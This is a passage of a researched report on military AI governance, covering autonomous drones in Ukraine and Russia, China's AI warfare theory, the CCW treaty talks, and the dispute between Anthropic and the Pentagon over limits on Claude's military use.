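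Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September similarly said that human approval may not be enough to keep control as AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A rule could address this by specifying what reviewers must check, such as a picture less than thirty days old for every building. In the invented headquarters, that would limit ten reviewers to 1,440 buildings a day, however many the software recommended. Commanders would feel that limit in the first week of a war, so they would probably prefer a rule that requires only human judgment.

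## Do Ukraine, Russia and China follow the same order?

They do not. Ukraine and Russia used AI in battle first and have published few rules for it since. Chinese officers have written about AI warfare for about ten years, during which China has not fought a war.

### Ukraine's volunteer map

Ukraine's nearest equivalent to Maven is Delta, which began as a digital map of enemy positions. Its creators came from Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that flew drones to gather intelligence. Some of them joined the army in 2016 and built the first version in their new unit, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*. The unit did not last, and an innovation centre at the defence ministry later took over the project.

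The government approved Delta on 4 February 2023, as Kyiv Independent's *Government introduces NATO standard Delta management defense system* reported. Soldiers had already used it to defend Kyiv and recapture Kherson, according to Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command*. The whole defence sector had officially adopted it by August 2024. The approval came about seven years after the first version but less than a year after Russia's full-scale invasion, so the larger war apparently sped up official approval too.

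The approval let the armed forces introduce Delta and keep its data on servers abroad, where it was safer from Russian cyberattacks. Neither measure covers how carefully an officer must check a target on the map. Many of the habits of working with Delta came from users and programmers. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes how drone crews risked jamming one another and duplicating missions, so the developers added a shared timetable. By late 2024 crews were using it to plan about 106,000 missions a month. Some units have organised all their communication around Delta's messaging service. A territorial defence battalion wrote its own program for analysing drone video, and the ministry's centre improved it and added it to Delta.

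The ministry also built image-recognition software called Avengers, which it said was finding about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in September 2024. The developers planned to put the same software into drones.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

Ukraine and Russia both rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. The radio link tends to fail during the dive, when the pilot needs it most, because hills and buildings block the signal and there may be a jammer next to the target.

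One remedy is to let a cheap computer fly the last stretch. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains how this works on the Molniya, a Russian drone made of foam and plywood. The operator locks on to a target, and the software follows it as a moving, high-contrast patch of the picture, without distinguishing a tank from a tractor. If the link to the operator fails, the drone keeps steering towards the patch.

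Ukrainian firms were selling add-on modules of this kind by 2024. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of nearly seven. Few commanders would wait for a manual before using guidance that effective. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units now fly a drone with such guidance from one firm, The Fourth Law. NPR calls the drone autonomous, but under the US definitions it is semi-autonomous as long as a person selects the target.

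Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones on long optical cables, which keep the pilot in control until impact. But the cable is heavy, so the drone has to carry less explosive or fly a shorter distance.

Ukraine does not appear to have published a directive, training manual or legal review specific to last-stage guidance. Its drone units, which became a separate branch of the armed forces in 2024, presumably have internal instructions. A 1977 treaty obliges Ukraine, Russia and China to review the legality of new weapons but not to publish the results, so unpublished reviews may exist.

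Ukraine has also begun to use AI for more than last-stage guidance. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drones had attacked targets without human oversight on a small scale. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Russian security sources claim that Ukrainian AI drones often fly deep into Russia with no operator (Lenta.ru's *ВСУ доверили удары по России ИИ* (2026)). Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the drones choose their own targets, because a person may have entered the target's location before launch.

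### What is known about the V2U

On 9 June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service announced that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that Russian forces were already using it on the Sumy front, in north-eastern Ukraine. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the service also suggested that the drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the ground.

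CSIS's study of Russian drones gives the evidence for the claim about targets, most of which comes from Ukrainian specialists:

- The drone carries an Nvidia computer that reportedly runs YOLOv5, a common image-recognition program, trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people.
- V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems. Those from October and November had no means of communication at all.
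- In May 2025 a group of seven reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked.

The May attack is the most alarming evidence but probably the weakest. Drones intercepted a month later still had modems, so a person may have redirected the group. The lack of modems in later drones is much firmer evidence that nobody chose targets during their flights, although a drone without a modem could also be flying to fixed coordinates. The case that the V2U chooses its own targets therefore depends on both its software and the missing modem.

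In a similar case on 6 July 2026, a newer Molniya, a Russian drone, hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation in which Ukrainian experts explained why they thought the drone had been fully autonomous. The six or so drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas, and none gave off radio signals. The experts could also read the code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, but the article did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the civilians.

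According to the experts, an operator sets a destination such as a petrol station, and the drone then picks something there to hit, such as a propane tank. If so, how to classify the drone is debatable. If the operator chose that station as the target, the drone arguably chooses only where to hit it, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in the American sense. The drone does choose the target if the operator sent it to a district to look for fuel tanks.

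Russia now makes these claims too. On 28 August 2026 a Russian deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, said that Russia was paying special attention to AI modules that find and strike targets by themselves, according to Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026). A week later the Russian state outlet RT quoted Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian president, as saying that Russia was ahead with the V2U and the new Molniya and that Ukraine did not yet use such technology on a large scale (Скубей (2026), in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*). Beskrestnov's statement is more believable because he was admitting a Ukrainian weakness, while Yevkurov had reason to boast, though Beskrestnov may also have been seeking money.

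### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

Researchers disagree about whether Russia has fielded fully autonomous systems. CSIS's study of Russia concludes that it has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* contradicts itself, first stating that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, then a few pages later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* is more sceptical, and finds that drones with machine learning still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

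Much of this is a disagreement about the threshold for autonomy. *Defining Autonomy* uses "end-to-end" to mean that the drone receives a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack. The US definition of an autonomous weapon requires much less. A V2U that flies a planned route and attacks the first lorry it recognises would meet the US definition but would not be end-to-end. The US definition matters more to the question of who sets the rules, because it marks the point at which a person stops choosing whom or what to attack. Judging by the published evidence, Russia has probably passed that point, though it is unclear on what scale.

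### Russia's promises on human control

Russia had taken a position on human control before anyone reported the V2U. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it accepted that human control was important. It called for a way for an operator, or a higher-level control system, to change a weapon's mode or switch it off, but left the form of control to each state.

Nobody can switch off a V2U without a modem once it has launched. Russia's public promise in the 2022 paper seems to have had little effect on its engineers. The paper was a diplomatic statement that left Russia ample room to depart from it, and there is no sign that drone units ever received it as an order. If it does count as a rule, the rule came first, and Russian forces appear to have abandoned it because of jamming.

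Domestic law is unlikely to supply the missing rules. In February 2025 a deputy prime minister said the state should regulate AI "neither too early nor too late", which restates the Collingridge dilemma without resolving it. A draft law followed in March 2026, but it exempts defence and security and would not take effect until September 2027.

Russia's drone organisations also came after the drones themselves. Volunteers began training operators in 2022 through groups such as Project Archangel. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up a centre, Rubicon, partly modelled on these groups, and absorbed some experienced volunteer units. A separate drone branch, responsible for developing doctrine, followed in 2025, and a military academy may open in 2027. Production of the Molniya drone similarly moved from garage workshops to the state.

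Russia had also tried planning first. In 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt presented a plan for a large uncrewed aircraft to command a swarm of ten small ones. CSIS found no evidence that anyone had used such a swarm, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. It is odd that Russia now fields systems first, since Soviet theorists described precision warfare before their army could wage it. The change is probably because Soviet officers under Ogarkov had years of peace to develop their ideas, while Russian engineers since 2022 have had to deal with jamming during a war.

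### China's theory of intelligentized warfare

China looks like the best modern case of theory coming first. Like the Soviet theorists, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) divides modern warfare into stages: mechanised, then "informationized" (built around computer networks), and finally "intelligentized" (built around AI). Xi Jinping called for faster development of military intelligentization in October 2017. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

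Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) surveyed early PLA writing on military AI. PLA writers expected AI to speed up intelligence work and command, and to control swarms of cheap drones that could overwhelm expensive ships and aircraft. Some thought combat would eventually become too fast for people to make individual decisions, leaving them to supervise. Much of this thinking came from watching the United States, including Project Maven, and from the shock of a computer beating a champion at the board game Go in 2016. China therefore developed its theory before using such weapons itself, but after others had begun experimenting with military AI.

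Sam Bresnick of CSET read 59 Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that many authors doubted whether the PLA had the data, networks and testing it needed. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has few combat recordings to train software on.

Outsiders can read Chinese officers' debates in journal articles, but these articles are not doctrine. The PLA issued a trial outline for joint operations in November 2020 that sits near the top of its doctrine, but the text is secret, so outsiders cannot read what it requires of units.

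China's public position on autonomous weapons dates from April 2018, when its diplomats said they favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Their definition was so narrow that such a ban would barely constrain China. It covered only weapons that operate without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Even a V2U that nobody can recall would probably fall outside this definition, because nothing suggests that it learns in flight.

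China showed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged "robot wolves" at its military parade on 3 September 2025, and officials said the equipment on parade was in active service. The Jiutian, a large drone that can release smaller ones in flight, first flew in December 2025. In January 2026, state television reported on a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. The claims about service and performance come from the government, and none of this shows whether any of these machines is allowed to choose a target.

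### The three countries by date

| Case | Concept | First use in war | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, Delta | 2016, volunteers' map | In Donbas, well before approval | February 2023, approval of the system |
| Ukraine, last-stage guidance | No separate concept known | By 2024 (makers' claims) | None public |
| Ukraine, drones that choose targets | No separate concept known | By October 2023 (maker's claim), tests in Crimea by July 2026 (government claim) | None public |
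| Russia, V2U | No separate concept known | May or June 2025 (enemy intelligence) | 2022, general promise at the UN talks |
| China, AI warfare | By 2017 | None known | 2018, narrow position at the UN talks; 2020, secret joint doctrine |

The dates for drones that choose their own targets matter most, but they are the least reliable in the table, because companies want to sell drones and each army has reasons to describe the other's weapons as out of control.

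### Is it war that puts fielding first?

The table seems to suggest so, but the test itself produces part of the pattern. A country at peace cannot use a weapon in battle, so China's result could hardly have been different. If the comparison is with fielding rather than use in battle, China looks less unusual. China says it has uncrewed combat aircraft in service, and its only public limit on their autonomy is a definition that hardly any real weapon would meet.

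Technology does not explain the difference well either. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars, and the V2U's sits on a Chinese circuit board, so Chinese engineers could certainly build something similar. But Russian and Ukrainian engineers faced an enemy who kept jamming their radio links. War against an enemy who can do this fits the cases better than war alone, which may not be enough. American forces managed with remotely piloted drones while their enemies could seldom jam them.

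McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will completely replace human targeting. This may not be inevitable, because crews facing the same jamming used optical cables to keep a person in control, despite the extra weight. But cables suit short flights and one pilot per drone, so they would be little help to an army that wanted one soldier to direct 200 drones.

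China shows that an army can develop a theory of AI warfare in peacetime, but not yet that the theory would restrain anyone. Some PLA writers already expect people to be too slow for decisions that Ukrainian and Russian pilots still mostly make. Chinese doctrine could therefore come before the weapons are fielded and still allow machines more freedom than crews at war have given them.

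## Can a treaty on autonomous weapons still come before their use?

It is already too late for a treaty to come before the use of many autonomous weapons. Automatic air defences and radar-hunting drones were in service decades before the UN talks began, and Russia's V2U drone has probably been choosing its own targets since 2025. A treaty could still come before the first confirmed use of a weapon that picks out people to attack, but negotiators left a ban on such weapons out of their July 2026 draft.

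### Thirteen years of talks

In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that contains the blinding-laser protocol, agreed to hold informal discussions on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which they have reconvened every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

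The group first received a mandate to draft anything like a treaty in 2023, when the parties asked it to formulate elements of an "instrument" without prejudging its nature. This left open whether the result would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised between meetings. Even in the final year, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed only ten days of formal sessions. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

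The UN General Assembly has also worked on the subject. No state has a veto there, but its resolutions are not binding. It passed one on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025 and held consultations in New York in May 2025. The 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, urged the CCW to finish its text with a view to future negotiations. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) called this a "modest approach" and reported that 156 states backed the resolution. The United States voted for the first two resolutions but opposed the third. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but states have missed that deadline.

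### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully or acceptably, and to limit how forces use the rest. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, follows this approach.

Its first part prohibits attacking civilians, weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and any use whose effects a force cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The second part calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it. For example, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission through machine learning.

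Nearly everything in the first part is already illegal. An army may not attack civilians with any weapon, autonomous or otherwise, so repeating the rule adds little. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions that would go further:

- A ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact would trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC doubts that such a weapon could reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
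- A restriction to things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but by the time a drone finds it, it may be carrying schoolchildren again. Earlier drafts had contained this restriction.

The text also lost some of its stronger provisions. A draft of November 2024 banned weapons that lacked human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) complained in January that the December version only directed states to ensure such control and did not prohibit weapons that lacked it. Human Rights Watch also reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on further cuts in September. The final report no longer mentions design and development, and it no longer requires weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

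Of these cuts, the removal of design and development may matter most. Before any unit receives a weapon, engineers settle much of what its operator can see and stop, so a treaty that covers only use would reach those decisions late. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, still requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, but the United States is not a party.

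### Who wants a treaty

Support grew quickly. Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group, reported that 42 states were ready in September 2025 to negotiate on the rolling text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by August 2026, and in November 98 in favour of a binding instrument. These counts measure slightly different things, so they show the growth only roughly. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of a push to finish within a year.

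Supporters of a treaty argue that the law of war places duties on states and people, so it may be unclear who is accountable when a machine selects the wrong target. According to Reuters, Russia and the United States reply that existing law is enough. The United States has also argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians, which is plausible for some weapons.

If existing law is enough, as opponents argue, it is odd that they fight so hard over a text that mostly repeats it. If the law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can limit, requiring predictability should add little. They may have a better reason to resist the word "explainable", because engineers often cannot explain why a machine-learning system classified a picture as it did. Taken literally, the word could rule out most new systems, which is presumably why some campaigners want it and some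 armed forces oppose it.

### The night of 20 November

The seventh CCW review conference, in November 2026, had to decide what to do with the group's text. Any of the 128 parties could block a decision, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording of the text after that. Løvold wants a treaty, but his account is the most detailed available.

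At the start of the week, a clear majority favoured negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the proposal had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions" and "restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all three words, and its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the references to prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

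The parties agreed to spend up to two years working out an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it will be binding. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that supports new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

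Even if states adopted a protocol, it would take a while to have legal effect. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after twenty states accept it, and the blinding-laser protocol took two years and nine months from adoption to entry into force. At the same pace, a protocol adopted in November 2028 would enter into force in August 2031, and Russia could still decline to join.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. Supporters of a treaty could then negotiate without a Russian veto, as states did for landmines. They would probably get a stronger treaty, but several of the states most likely to use the weapons would not join. That might still be worth doing, since a treaty can make a weapon harder to sell or justify publicly, even though it would have little immediate effect on Russian drone production.

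### Promises without a treaty

Governments that could not agree on a treaty have also tried voluntary promises. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM:

| Summit | Result |
|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China, back a call to action |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states back a more detailed blueprint, without China |
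| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending sign a list of principles, without the United States or China |

At the first summit the United States also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under it, states should test their systems, keep the ability to switch them off, train people to avoid automation bias and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. An early version included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 did not. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Israel but not Russia or China. None appears to have formally withdrawn since then, though the American refusal to sign in Spain suggests that the United States, the declaration's main sponsor, has lost interest.

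The declaration took nine months to finish, so voluntary rules can be quick, but it still came after AI targeting software was in use. American units had been using Project Maven for about six years by then, and Israel's army had used such software in the war of May 2021. The declaration also committed the United States to little that was new, because an American directive already contained most of the same ideas for weapons. It looks more like a way to spread existing American policy than a new restraint on American forces.

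### Early for some targets

Whether a treaty would still be an ex ante rule depends on what the weapon attacks.

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy to destroy air-defence radars, and it has been in service since the early 1990s. A crew launches it from a truck towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles for a few hours, searches for radar signals that match its stored list, and dives at the source of a match. The crew chooses the area and the kinds of radar but does not need to know which radar it will hit. Israel has sold it to several countries, including China and India. Reports of its use in battle are scarce, so its first attack is hard to date, but a treaty in 2028 would come more than thirty years after it entered service.

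The best-known possible case of an autonomous attack on people involves the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with rotors. The UN panel's 2021 report on its use in Libya in 2020 described it as programmed to attack without a data link, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability", but did not establish that one had killed anyone in that mode. The manufacturer says that an operator has to choose the target. The report provides good evidence that the drones were in Libya, but much weaker evidence of what they did autonomously.

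| What the weapon attacks | Earliest known case | Could a 2028 treaty come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and aircraft | Phalanx, in service from 1980 | No |
| Radars | Harpy, in service from the early 1990s | No |
| Vehicles and fuel tanks | V2U, probably 2025 | Probably not |
| People | Kargu-2, 2020, disputed | Possibly |

News reports reflect the same uncertainty. In August 2026, NTB's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* said that nobody had confirmed the existence of a weapon that selects and attacks people without human involvement, though some missile defences run by themselves. Shortly afterwards, Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that countries were already using weapons able to select targets without human intervention. Both reports can be right, because only the first refers specifically to weapons that attack people.

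The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people therefore has the best chance of coming before such weapons are in regular use. It would need to come soon, because the V2U's software can reportedly already recognise people.

### Does the draft fit what states already own?

Bode and Watts feared that decades of automated air defence would define what diplomats accept as human control. Negotiators have an obvious motive to let this happen, because a stricter standard could outlaw their own navies' missile defences.

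The December 2025 draft partly supports this worry. Its definition covers Phalanx and the Harpy because it includes weapons that select a target within limits a human has set. Both could also pass most of its tests for human control. Phalanx stays on its ship, and a sailor can turn it off. The Harpy attacks only once, against one kind of target, and runs out of fuel after a few hours.

The draft's requirement on switching weapons off is especially easy to meet. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy or disable itself. A drone without a radio, which nobody could recall after launch, might meet this requirement by blowing itself up at the end of its flight.

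The draft also allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". An earlier version excluded mines, although Article 36 (2024), a British group that campaigns on weapons law, pointed out that mines fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. The exclusion has a fairly innocent explanation, though, since other treaties already deal with mines.

The September 2026 definition matches existing arsenals less closely. It describes a combination of weapons and technology "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. The chair said that the meaning was the same. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) disagrees, using the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without that data, so the old wording would have excluded the station, but the new wording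 might include it. Sensors and analysis software could likewise count as parts of an autonomous weapon and need legal review. If governments wanted to protect systems they already own, the new wording served that aim poorly. They may have preferred it because each could interpret it in its own way.

The definition excludes software that only recommends targets to a commander, as long as a person really decides. The treaty would then not cover the form of military AI that has affected the most people so far.

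The talks can matter without producing a treaty, because they make governments defend practices they once left unexplained. Before 2014, hardly anyone asked a defence ministry how much its air-defence crews decided themselves. Since then, China has had to define what it would ban, and Russia has put in writing that operators should be able to switch a weapon off. Critics can compare that statement with drones that carry no radio, which operators cannot switch off after launch.

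Having to justify their weapons restrains states only weakly, however. Some governments have used the talks to present their automated weapons as best practice, which makes those weapons more acceptable, and there is no public example of a state changing a weapon because it had to defend it in Geneva. The talks have also become less open. Russia's procedural objections forced the review conference to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats settled much of the final wording behind closed doors.

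## Can a supplier's limits bind a military user?

Judging by the one large public dispute so far, a supplier's limits bind a military user only while the military wants to keep the supplier. Anthropic supplied its language model Claude to the Pentagon on condition that nobody use it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. The company refused, and the Pentagon ordered Claude off its systems.

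### The contract and its two limits

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviews both sides' emails and sworn statements. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than Anthropic's commercial terms, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited the two uses.

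This caused no trouble for about two years. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

The limits were narrow. They do not appear to have barred Claude from recommending targets to people, as it did for Central Command in the Iran war. The company also did not object to partly autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine.

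In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform, and officials asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

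The two sides therefore disagreed only about legal uses that Anthropic would not support, but there are more of these than one might expect. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after senior review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. On surveillance, Anthropic's chief executive pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

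Matters got worse in January, when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

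### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, and take Claude without the limits.

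Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that today's most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. He also said the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was necessary.

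The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and just wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Unlike the governments that gave up weapons they could manage without, the Pentagon rejected limits on things it said it did not want to do. The dispute therefore seems to have been mainly about who decides how the military uses AI, though officials may also have expected to want autonomous weapons later.

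On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

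Some officials did not behave as if Anthropic were a threat. On 4 March, the day the company received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

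| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

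Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, without first giving the company a chance to respond. She also found that section 3252 is aimed at hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so even the ruling that Anthropic won gave the company no right to keep selling Claude with the limits attached.

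Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, and that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety.

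Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law meant deceptive acts, because it appears in a list with words like "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The undisputed technical facts support Anthropic's case on the models already installed. The company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change a model or shut it down once it is installed. Katsas has a fair point about later versions, because a company that openly opposes a use could train the next model to refuse it. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model, and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

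Katsas's argument also applies to every company that trains its own models. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other such model. It also argued there that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract stated. If so, signing the "any lawful use" clause would not have removed the danger.

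On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law still stands.

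### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic and published parts of the contract soon afterwards. The published parts allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to existing rules, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target.

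OpenAI relied more on engineering. It would supply its models only through the cloud, which makes it harder to put one inside a drone, and would run its own safety filters. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called this safety layer "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of the message and wrote that it did not reflect his considered views.

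Less is public about Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to press reports in February, xAI accepted all lawful uses for classified work, with no specific limits mentioned. Google reportedly agreed in April to allow use for any lawful government purpose. Its contract reportedly states that the system should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract also reportedly gives Google no veto and requires it to adjust its filters when the government asks. More than 100 Google workers had asked in February for limits like Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026).

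If these reports are right, the companies differ less in their stated aims than in their contracts. OpenAI's and Google's contracts also address autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but they let the government judge its own compliance. The Pentagon could accept those terms because they required it to give up very little.

### The White House's terms for suppliers

NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, also made the Pentagon's position policy for all national security agencies. The White House told them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on.

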